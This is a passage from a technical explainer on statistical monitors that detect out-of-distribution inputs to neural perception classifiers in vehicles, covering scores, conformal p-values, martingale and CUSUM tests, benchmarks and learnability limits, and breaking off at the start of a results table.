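# Detecting out-of-distribution and non-nominal inputs to neural perception classifiers: statistical tests and the cost of false alarms

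## What is a non-nominal input, and what does a monitor do about it?

Cars, drones, aircraft and robots use neural networks called perception classifiers to turn sensor data, usually camera images, into labels such as "pedestrian" or "clear road", which a controller acts on. Engineers train a classifier on example images and then validate it by measuring how often it errs on images from outside the training set. This error rate holds for inputs like the ones they tested. If none of those images contained snow, they have no error rate for a snowstorm. The classifier still labels every image, often with high confidence, as Lee, Park and Kang (2026) point out in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*.

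Engineers therefore add a monitor, a component that tests inputs while the machine is running and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble the conditions of training and validation. Inputs from those conditions are called nominal, and inputs that differ from them statistically, for whatever reason, are called non-nominal. Machine-learning researchers call nearly the same thing out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data drawn from a different distribution than the training set. After an alarm, the machine switches to a fallback, such as braking, landing or handing control to a person.

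### The loop and its fallback

In a car with a forward camera, the classifier labels each frame, the controller uses the label to set brake and throttle, and the car's movement affects what the camera records next. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes this loop in general form. In its simulated emergency-braking system, the camera delivers 20 frames per second and the car starts at 90 to 100 km/h, roughly 100 metres from a stationary car. At 90 km/h, the moving car travels 1.25 metres between frames and, without braking, would reach the obstacle after about 80 frames. A wrong label in one frame may do no harm, because the next frame can correct it, but if the error lasts two seconds, the car covers about half the distance to the obstacle.

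The monitor runs beside the classifier and processes the same frame. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish monitors that use the image itself, values inside the network, the network's output, or a second sensor. None of them has the correct label to compare with, because no human annotates frames while a car is on the road. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, treat this lack of ground truth as a defining feature of run-time monitoring.

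After an alarm, a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network could take over, but Ferreira and colleagues note that such a controller is hard to build when only a neural network can interpret the scene. Designers often settle for a human driver or an emergency stop, though the driver may not react in time and a stop can be unsafe on a motorway. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes another arrangement for automated vehicles, in which a separate perception path without AI takes over and the monitor records the unusual scene for later retraining. In the running example, the fallback is braking, to a standstill if necessary, so a false alarm has physical consequences too.

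### Five frames from one crossing

For a classifier trained only on daytime images of dry city streets, an image of a pedestrian waiting at the kerb of a street crossing at noon is a nominal input, because the training set contains thousands of similar images.

Fog lowers an image's contrast and softens its edges, but a pedestrian in the image should still be labeled a pedestrian. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, in which the distribution of the images, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the image, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists more rain or fog than the designers anticipated as one of the causes.

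Suppose a dog runs across the road on a clear day. If the classifier has no label for dogs, every answer it can return is wrong, and cleaning up the image would not help. Ferreira and colleagues call this novelty and use the dog as their example. The terminology is not settled. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic shift" for unknown classes, whereas Ferreira and colleagues reserve the term for known objects in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck.

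A sensor fault corrupts the image even when the scene is ordinary. For example, a loose mounting can blur the picture, or a block of pixels can go dead. A second, working camera would still show an ordinary crossing. If the cause were the fog or the dog, the second camera would show it too.

In the last frame, somebody has painted black lines on the asphalt so that the classifier will label them as lane markings. This is an adversarial input, one that an attacker has chosen to cause a wrong output. In Karunanayake and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker adds a perturbation δ of size at most some small ε to an image x, and succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images.

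The boundary between nominal and non-nominal inputs can be unclear. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that out-of-distribution (OOD) data has no generally agreed precise definition. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty by brightening a set of photographs step by step. Their network's accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, with no clear step at which the photographs become OOD.

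A written specification only partly settles which inputs are nominal. Safety engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions for which they intend the system. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car for the European market, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may have so few training examples that the network never learned it. Training data can also fall outside the specification. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a runway dataset fell inside the domain they had specified for a landing system. For a monitor, the nominal conditions are the ones that training and validation covered, even where these differ from the specification.

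### Departure, error and intent

Whether a frame departs from nominal conditions, whether the classifier mislabels it, and whether someone meant harm are separate matters, and all eight combinations can occur. A non-nominal frame is therefore not necessarily wrong or dangerous, and an adversarial frame is not necessarily an extreme case of both.

| Departs from nominal? | Wrong label? | Hostile intent? | Example |
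|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pedestrian at noon, correct label |
| No | Yes | No | Pedestrian at noon, labelled "clear road" |
| Yes | No | No | Pedestrian in fog, correct label |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dog on the road, labelled "pedestrian" |
| No | No | Yes | Attacker parks an ordinary van at an angle that often confuses the classifier; this time the label is correct |
| No | Yes | Yes | The same van, and the trick works |
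| Yes | No | Yes | Painted lines on the road that the classifier ignores |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Painted lines that the classifier labels as a lane |

Guérin and colleagues define departure and error separately. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs it classifies correctly, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true label. The scope varies with the network's weights, whereas the nominal set depends only on the data. The two sets overlap heavily, which makes testing for departure worthwhile, but a network can generalise to fog it never met in training and can misclassify a nominal input, such as an image taken at noon on a clear day. Sinha and colleagues add that errors on nominal inputs persist even when the operating conditions match the training conditions exactly, because a finite training set represents rare cases poorly.

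Researchers disagree about how to classify invisible perturbations. Dario and colleagues count them among the errors on in-distribution data, while Karunanayake and colleagues treat them as the smallest kind of covariate shift. The disagreement is partly about terminology. A perturbed frame does not come from the process that produced the nominal frames, so strictly speaking it departs from them, but whether a monitor detects the departure depends on what the monitor measures.

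Unlike the other two properties, intent may leave no trace in the frame. A strip of black tape produces the same pixels whether it fell off a lorry or an attacker placed it there. A monitor that receives only those pixels can at best infer intent from patterns that attacks tend to share.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The monitor must decide whether a frame is nominal, using evidence that fluctuates even when the inputs are nominal. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this decision as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for such problems. The null hypothesis is that the frame x comes from the nominal distribution P. The alternative is that it comes from some distribution Q in a family that excludes P. The monitor computes a score that rises as the frame looks less like nominal data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

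A monitor can raise a false alarm on a nominal frame or fail to detect a non-nominal one. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the scores of familiar objects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of unknown objects follow the same curve shifted by 2. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that 95% of nominal frames pass, and later raises it so that 99% pass. In each cell below, the first figure is for the lower threshold and the second is for the higher one.

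| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal frame | False alarm: 5% → 1% | Correct silence: 95% → 99% |
| Non-nominal frame | Correct alarm: 64% → 37% | Missed detection: 36% → 63% |

Raising the threshold removes four-fifths of the false alarms but lets through nearly twice as many non-nominal frames. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. To do that, the engineer needs a score that better separates nominal from non-nominal frames, or evidence from more than one frame.

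*A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) gives 10%, 5% and 1% as typical false-alarm rates. These rates suit a researcher who runs a test once. At 20 frames per second, however, a rate of 5% per frame produces on average one false alarm per second of ordinary driving, and a rate of 1% produces one every five seconds.

An alarm also does not prove that a frame comes from another distribution. Cai and Koutsoukos list three explanations for an extreme score: the frame comes from another distribution, it is rare but nominal, or the data violate the test's assumption that frames are drawn independently from one distribution. The false-alarm rate is the share of nominal frames that set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. If almost all driving is nominal, most alarms can be false even when this rate is low.

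Whether an alarm is false also depends on the null hypothesis. Under the usual null, that the frame is nominal, an alarm over a pedestrian in fog is a success even if the classifier labels the pedestrian correctly. Guérin and colleagues would rather judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs. The natural null is then that the classifier's label is correct, which makes the same alarm a false one.

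A departure such as a fog bank lasts for hundreds of frames, so a monitor that misses the first few can still detect it. It is therefore useful to measure the detection delay, the time between the onset of the departure and the alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos count it in frames, starting when the simulated rain exceeds the heaviest rain in the training data. At 20 frames per second, a delay of 20 frames is one second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms tends to lengthen the delay as well as cause more missed departures.

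### Why only the null can be learned from data

Engineers need very different knowledge for the two rows of the table. For the nominal row, they can choose a threshold without knowing anything about fog, dogs or paint. They can drive the car under the intended conditions, hold back 10,000 frames from training, and put the threshold just above the 9,500th-lowest score. The false-alarm rate will then be close to 5%, provided that later nominal driving resembles those frames.

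The missed-detection rate depends on the kind of departure, so the figures in the other row apply only to the assumed shift of 2. If the unknown objects had been only 1 unit away, the lower threshold would have missed 74% of them instead of 36%. At 4 units, it would have missed about 1%. The false-alarm rate is 5% in every case.

Engineers can collect examples of some non-nominal inputs, such as foggy footage, blurred images and known attacks. But Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that anyone who had examples of future threats would normally add them to the training set, so a monitor is mainly needed for the threats that nobody collected. Guérin and colleagues therefore describe the usual monitor as a one-class classifier, which has examples of what to accept but none of what to reject.

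More nominal data cannot fully close this gap. For any score and threshold the engineer picks, some distribution other than P also places exactly 5% of its frames above the threshold, so the alarm sounds no more often on it than in normal driving. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that guarantees for learning to detect OOD data require assumptions about which distributions may turn up. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that detection is often learnable in a weaker, "non-uniform" sense, roughly that the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, and suggests this as one reason why detectors work in practice despite the impossibility results. Neither paper identifies the departures a particular car will meet. Engineers can estimate a false-alarm rate from a fair sample of ordinary driving alone, but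 a detection rate means little unless they also list the departures it was measured on.

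## How is a single frame scored, and where does its threshold come from?

The monitor's test needs a threshold and a score for each frame, called a nonconformity score. Engineers can compute the score in almost any way without affecting the guarantee on false alarms, but their choice determines how well the monitor detects non-nominal inputs.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The cheapest scores reuse numbers that the classifier has already produced. A network with C labels ends in C numbers z₁, …, z_C, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

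softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The largest of these is the classifier's confidence, and 1 minus the confidence is the standard baseline score. It relies on strange images spreading the output over several labels, which they often don't do. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of them got a confidence between 0.95 and 1. Softmax outputs must sum to 1 across the ten digits even when the picture shows a boot, and the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a confidence near 1. Dividing the logits by 3 before the softmax makes the outputs more even, and a confidence cutoff of 0.6 then removed a large part of the clothing without spoiling performance on the digits.

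Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. The logits (12, 2, 2) and (4, −6, −6) give the same confidence, 0.9999, because only the differences between them count. The energy score keeps the size:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The energy is about −12 for the first set and −4 for the second. Networks tend to produce larger logits for images like those they trained on, so a higher energy suggests that the frame is less like the training images.

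### Distances between features

The layer before the logits represents the image as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, its features φ(x). A monitor can record the mean and standard deviation of each feature on nominal images, then flag an image when any feature lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. Cheng and colleagues point out that this misses unusual combinations of features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A frame with the values 2 and −2 passes both checks, although hardly any nominal frame has that combination.

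The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. If μ_c is the average feature list of the training images with label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how the features vary together, the squared distance to label c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest d_c over all labels. In the example, the frame (2, 2) lies about 2 units from the mean and the frame (2, −2) about 9. A recent refinement, which Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, also adopt, first scales every feature list to length 1.

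The Mahalanobis distance treats the features of each label as one elliptical cloud. A nearest-neighbour score instead takes the average distance from φ(x) to the k closest training images, so it can handle a cloud of any shape. However, the vehicle has to store the training data and search it 20 times a second, so Cai and Koutsoukos reject this score.

Recording neuron activation patterns is a cruder and faster way to represent the training data. For each neuron in a chosen layer, the monitor writes 1 if the output is above zero and 0 otherwise, which turns a frame into a string such as 10110. Engineers store every string that occurred in training. At run time, the score is the Hamming distance to the closest stored string, which is the number of positions where the two differ, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a small threshold κ. Cheng and colleagues describe a way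 to store the strings as a decision diagram, so that lookup time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The strings don't record how large an output is, so 0.1 and 50 both become 1. Training images never trigger an alarm, because their strings are all stored, so they can't be used to estimate how often new images of ordinary streets will trigger one.

### Networks trained only to recognise nominal images

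Some monitors use a separate network, such as a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image x into a bell-shaped distribution over short codes, and its decoder draws a code from that distribution and rebuilds an image x′. The autoencoder is trained on nominal images, so it learns to rebuild similar images well. The score is the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x′‖², summed over all pixels.

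The reconstruction score rises for anything the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, whether or not it is important. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drive under nominal weather, the score jumped as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, then fell once the sign was out of view. In *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues (2021) tried to correct for this by giving more weight to pixels that strongly affected the predicted label, but this made almost no difference to detection.

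Deep support vector data description scores a frame without reconstructing it. Engineers train a network g to map nominal images as close as possible to a fixed point c, then score a new frame by its squared distance from that point, ‖g(x) − c‖². The network could meet this goal perfectly by mapping every image to c, including non-nominal ones. To prevent that, engineers remove the constant terms from its layers and fix c beforehand as the average output of the untrained or pre-trained network.

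In the braking simulation, the perception network took about 4 milliseconds per frame and the distance-to-centre network about 2. The autoencoder monitor, which rebuilt each frame several times to steady the result, took 37 milliseconds with 10 copies and 75 with 20. At 20 frames per second, a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, so the version with 20 copies cannot keep up.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, call scores of this kind data-centric, since they ignore the classifier, and contrast them with model-centric scores such as confidence. Their own score combines a learned model of the nominal density p with the classifier's output f for its chosen label:

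Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f is the direction in which a small change to the image would alter f fastest, and Δf measures the curvature of f. The expression averages zero on nominal data, and its average moves away from zero only when the inputs shift in directions to which the classifier is sensitive. It therefore suits a monitor meant to catch wrong outputs, but it can miss unfamiliar scenes that differ from nominal data only in directions to which the classifier is insensitive.

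### From a score to a p-value

A reconstruction error of 310 can't be interpreted on its own. Cai and Koutsoukos use inductive conformal anomaly detection, which turns any score into a p-value in four steps.

1. Split the nominal images into a training set, which fits the score, and a calibration set of n images.
2. Score every calibration image and store the n results.
3. Give a new frame with score s the p-value p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).
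4. Raise an alarm if p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the engineer accepts.

The training and calibration sets have to be separate because an autoencoder reconstructs the images it trained on better than new ones. If engineers calibrated on training images, ordinary new frames would seem slightly unusual, and the false-alarm rate would exceed α.

If n = 999 and 4 calibration images score at least as high as the frame, then p = (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm at α = 0.005 but not at α = 0.001. In practice it doesn't need to compute p. With α = 0.005, it can use the fifth-largest calibration score as the threshold and raise an alarm whenever s exceeds it.

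To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the new frame is nominal and exchangeable with the calibration frames, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 frames is equally likely. If their scores are ranked from highest to lowest, the new frame is equally likely to land in any place, so it lands in the top five with probability 5/1,000. Its p is at most 0.005 only if it lands there, and ties can only raise p. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α for any score and any distribution of nominal images.

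The added 1 counts the new frame as one of the 1,000 being ranked. Cai and Koutsoukos, and also Cai and colleagues, leave it out and divide the count by n. The omission hardly matters in the worked case, since 4/999 is about 0.004. It does matter when no calibration score is as high as the new one, because p is then zero and falls below every possible α. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.001, such a monitor sounds an alarm whenever a frame outscores all 99, which happens for one nominal frame in a hundred, ten times the intended rate.

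Because of the 1, p can never fall below 1/(n + 1). In the example with 99 images, p is at least 0.01, so at α = 0.001 the monitor never raises an alarm. This makes the monitor useless at that threshold, but the limit is correct, because 99 images are too few to show that an event is rarer than one in a hundred. Cai and Koutsoukos calibrated their braking monitor on 2,040 images, so its minimum p is about 0.0005. For a second experiment, with lines painted on the road, they had 127 images, so the minimum is about 0.008. An engineer who wanted at most one false alarm per hour from single frames at 20 frames per second would need α = 1/72,000, and therefore about 72,000 calibration images, even if consecutive video frames are exchangeable.

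### What the guarantee leaves out

The probability in the guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the new frame and the calibration set, but an engineer calibrates only once. If the frames are independent and their scores have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate of a monitor with n = 999 and α = 0.005 follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 995. Its mean is the guaranteed 0.5%, but 90% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.2% and 0.9%, and the engineer can't tell from the procedure which rate a particular set has given. With 99,999 calibration images, the range shrinks to between 0.46% and 0.54%. Kozyra and Reinert describe a similar threshold, a quantile of held-out nominal scores, as controlling false alarms approximately, which is an accurate description of any single monitor of this type.

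The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the monitor detects anything. A monitor that ignored the camera and used random numbers as scores would satisfy it by raising an alarm on 0.5% of nominal frames, but would raise one on only 0.5% of frames in fog.

### Measuring how well a score separates

Detection therefore has to be measured on examples of non-nominal inputs, and researchers mostly report two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen non-nominal input scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, or 100%, and guessing gives 0.5. The two bell curves from the earlier example, two standard deviations apart, give 0.92. AUROC doesn't require a threshold and is the same whichever class counts as positive.

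FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, does depend on that choice. *OpenOOD*, the most widely used benchmark, counted nominal inputs as positive in its original version (2022) but counts OOD inputs as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists several well-known papers that cite one another but use different versions of FPR95 without explanation. The last two columns below show the result for the pair of bell curves just mentioned, and for a pair in which the non-nominal scores spread twice as widely.

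| Positive class | What FPR95 measures | Equal spread | Wider non-nominal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Share of non-nominal inputs missed when 5% of nominal ones set off an alarm | 36% | 43% |
| OOD | Share of nominal inputs that set off an alarm when 5% of non-nominal ones escape | 36% | 90% |

For a vehicle, the version that treats nominal inputs as the positive class is usually more informative, because engineers fix the false-alarm rate first and then check what the monitor misses.

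### Benchmark results

*OpenOOD v1.5* takes classifiers trained on standard photo collections (the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ones of ImageNet) and tests them on images of other things. It divides these into near-OOD sets, which resemble the training data or have proved hard for detectors, and far-OOD sets, such as textures or house numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. Some of their AUROC figures, in per cent:

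| Score | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (prunes activations, then computes energy) | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score does well on CIFAR-10 but falls behind plain confidence on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The results look worse as false-alarm rates. *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 48% for the softmax baseline on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 55% for CIFAR-100. Under the benchmark's convention, a monitor that caught 95% of the OOD images would reject about half of the ordinary ones.

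Larger classifiers and newer scores have since improved detection, but very unevenly. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on a strong recent classifier with 14 existing OOD sets, counting nominal images as positive. With the best score for each set, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as nominal was 1.2% for a collection of plants, 17% for NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set, and 48% for the hardest set. These figures are optimistic, because anyone installing a monitor has to choose the score before seeing the OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, which was close to chance in one column of the table above, has become one of the strongest scores, largely because features are now scaled to length 1.

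They then built a harder set from ImageNet itself. The original annotators had given some validation images labels that matched nothing in the picture. For example, they had labelled a Denison barb, a small striped fish, as an "electric ray". The team found 655 such images that belong to no ImageNet class. Across eight classifiers and all 21 scores, at least 64% of them passed as nominal. Because these images were collected in the same way as the nominal ones, differences in camera, framing or style cannot help a score detect them. Much of the success on other sets may depend on such differences. Cai and colleagues had found a similar pattern on a small scale in 2021. Their detector, trained on black-and-white digits, reached an AUROC of almost 1.0 on coloured digits and photographed house numbers, but only 0.68 to 0.94 on inputs from a class missing from training.

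A monitor can also use a vision-language model, which compares an image with written descriptions. The user adds names of things outside the nominal classes, and the monitor flags an image that matches one of those names better than the nominal ones. The results still depend heavily on the test set. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced the miss rate to 51% with a list of names generated by a language model. When they supplied the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the set, it fell to 6%. The model's features evidently separate the images well enough if the user can name in advance the kinds of object that will appear.

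A score fitted to one kind of OOD data, such as foggy footage, can perform much worse on other kinds. Lee and Kang trained a simple linear detector on the features, using nominal images and half of an OOD set, and tested it on the other half. On CIFAR-100 it reached an AUROC of 94.5%. When they fitted it on the other OOD sets instead and tested it on one left out of training, its AUROC dropped to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that uses no OOD data. On ImageNet it fell from 98.9% to 91.7%. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the particular OOD set it was trained on. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set did not cause a similar drop.

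All these numbers come from photo collections. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses the same CIFAR and ImageNet sets and the ResNet classifiers supplied by *OpenOOD*. The results are a reasonable basis for choosing which scores to try on a vehicle, but they poorly predict how often that vehicle will miss a dog.

### Why no score detects every departure

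Better scores will not close the gap completely, for reasons that learning theory makes precise. Let π be the share of non-nominal frames at run time. The overall error of a monitor is

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × missed-detection rate

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang et al.) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm trained only on nominal data approaches the lowest achievable R as the data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of nominal and OOD distributions under consideration.

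Their first impossibility theorems concern overlapping distributions. Suppose some hazy frames occur both in nominal driving and at the edge of a fog bank. The best rule rejects those frames if fog is common and accepts them if it is rare. The nominal data don't show how common fog will be, so no algorithm can learn the right rule from them.

Detection can remain difficult even when the two distributions never overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, so the condition technically holds, but the number is too large for this to help in practice. They also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, for instance when OOD images differ clearly from nominal ones in both content and style, and conclude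 that we should not expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, accept the impossibility but question how much of it comes from the definition. Fang and colleagues ask for one sample size that suffices for every pair of distributions, which is called uniform learnability. The weaker, non-uniform kind lets the algorithm go on collecting nominal data until it has enough for the case at hand, as long as it eventually stops. Several negative answers then become positive:

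| What engineers may assume | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| The regions lie more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the nominal region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Only if the nominal region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the nominal region is convex (without dents or holes) | No | No |
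| The same, and the nominal distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The first row is a stronger negative result than the earlier one, and its proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a sufficiently simple family of rules would guarantee uniform learnability. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. This family is very simple, yet infinitely many of its rules still fit the data after any finite sample. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), which is a quarter of all verdicts when half the frames are non-nominal.

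The algorithm for the second row draws a ball of radius τ around every nominal training image, accepts a frame that falls inside any of the balls, and rejects the rest. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. The rule never accepts an OOD frame, because every OOD image lies further than τ from every nominal one. As the training set grows, the balls cover more of the nominal region, and the false-alarm rate falls towards zero.

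This result is hard to apply to a car for two reasons. First, the number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of features. Filling a unit cube with boxes of side 0.1 takes 1,000 boxes in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten, and a feature list may have a thousand entries. Second, the engineer must know τ in advance, which means knowing how close a dangerous non-nominal input can come to the nominal ones. A suitable feature space may well put a comfortable gap between nominal inputs and a dog or a snowstorm. There is no such gap when an attacker changes every pixel of a nominal image by an invisible amount, because the altered image stays very close to the original.

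## How does a monitor judge a sequence of frames?

A low p-value on one frame is weak evidence, because nominal driving produces a p-value of 0.05 or less about once a second. A run of five such frames is much stronger evidence. If the p-values of different frames were independent, nominal driving would produce such a run only about once every two days, whereas a fog bank could produce one in a quarter of a second.

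Counting the p-values below 0.05 discards information, because it treats 0.0005 the same as 0.049 and ignores 0.051. Martingales, CUSUM tests and Fisher's method combine the p-values themselves. Their textbook forms assume that nominal frames are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not.

### Betting against the nominal hypothesis

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the frames are not nominal. Each frame multiplies the money by e·p^(e−1), where p is the frame's p-value and e is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (not Euler's number). The bet is fair, because the multiplier averages exactly 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it is for nominal frames. After n frames the gambler has

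M = e·p₁^(e−1) × e·p₂^(e−1) × … × e·pₙ^(e−1)

This product, M, is the power martingale, which Cai and Koutsoukos use in their monitors. With e = 0.5, each frame multiplies M by 0.5/√p, where p is the frame's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, so five such frames raise it from 1 to 3,125. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies M by 0.71, so five such frames lower it from 1 to about 0.18. M grows on any frame with a p-value below 0.25. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that if the monitor raises an alarm at M = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% for exchangeable frames.

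The best choice of e depends on how small the p-values will be after a departure, which nobody knows in advance. With a small e, the bet gains a lot on tiny p-values but loses a lot on ordinary ones. The simple mixture martingale avoids the choice by dividing the starting money equally among all values of e, which means integrating M over e from 0 to 1.

| e | After five p-values of 0.01 | After five p-values of 0.5 |
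|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 3,125 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.84 |
| Mixture | about 8,050 | 0.31 |

After a long run of nominal frames, M is slow to respond to a change. With e = 0.5, it typically shrinks by about 18% per nominal frame, so after one minute of ordinary driving it is near 10⁻¹⁰¹. (Its average stays at 1 only because of very rare sequences in which it grows enormous.) If every p-value then dropped to 0.01, M would need about 147 frames, more than 7 seconds, to reach 100, whereas a new martingale would need three frames. The mixture recovers faster because its components with e near 1 barely shrink, but it would still need about 40 frames.

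### Windows and running totals

A monitor can avoid this problem by discarding old frames. Cai and Koutsoukos's distance-to-centre monitor multiplies only the p-values of the last N frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the mixture exceeds a threshold τ. With N = 10, each frame drops out of the calculation after half a second.

A CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total S instead. If x is the evidence from frame t, the update is

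S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − δ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. The allowance δ is the amount of evidence that the engineer treats as normal for one frame. Evidence below it lowers the total and evidence above it raises the total. The max keeps S from falling below zero, so an hour of nominal driving does not build up a debt that a later departure has to pay off.

Cai and Koutsoukos use CUSUM in their autoencoder monitor. The monitor reconstructs each frame N times, gets a p-value from each reconstruction, and combines them into a mixture martingale for that frame alone. For each frame, it adds the natural logarithm of the martingale to a running total S and subtracts a constant δ. One of their settings is N = 10, δ = 6 and a threshold τ of 156. If all ten p-values for a frame are 0.5, the logarithm is about −1.6 and S falls by 7.6. If all ten are 0.01, the logarithm is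 about 19 and S rises by 13. Two ordinary frames are enough to cancel one odd frame, while 12 odd frames in a row, lasting 0.6 seconds, push S past the threshold.

A higher τ delays every alarm because more evidence has to accumulate first, whereas a higher δ can prevent the monitor from ever detecting a weak departure. For example, if drizzle produces frames with an average logarithm of 5 and δ is 6, S keeps drifting back towards zero however long the drizzle lasts.

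In the classical form of CUSUM, x is the log-likelihood ratio ln(g/f), where f is the probability density of the score under nominal conditions and g is its density after the change. This ratio is negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the test needs no separate allowance. The test gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate if f and g are known and successive scores are independent. But a monitor for unknown hazards doesn't have g. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the effect of not knowing g on a monitor that tracks how badly a car's software predicts the paths of other vehicles. When they replaced the true g with a copy of f shifted by a fixed amount, the average delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed.

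### The braking experiment of 2020

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on their emergency-braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system's perception network estimates the distance to a stationary car. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100 and affects the images but not the tyres' grip. They trained the network and the monitors on settings up to 20, then ran 200 episodes in which the rain started light and gradually increased. The setting stayed below 20 in 108 episodes and exceeded 20 in the other 92. In one of those 92, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, compared with an average of 0.56 metres on test images, and the vehicle hit the stationary car.

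The monitors missed none of the 92 rainy episodes at any of the 12 settings reported. The delays are averages, counted from when the rain exceeded 20.

| Monitor | N | δ | τ | False alarms in 108 episodes | Delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
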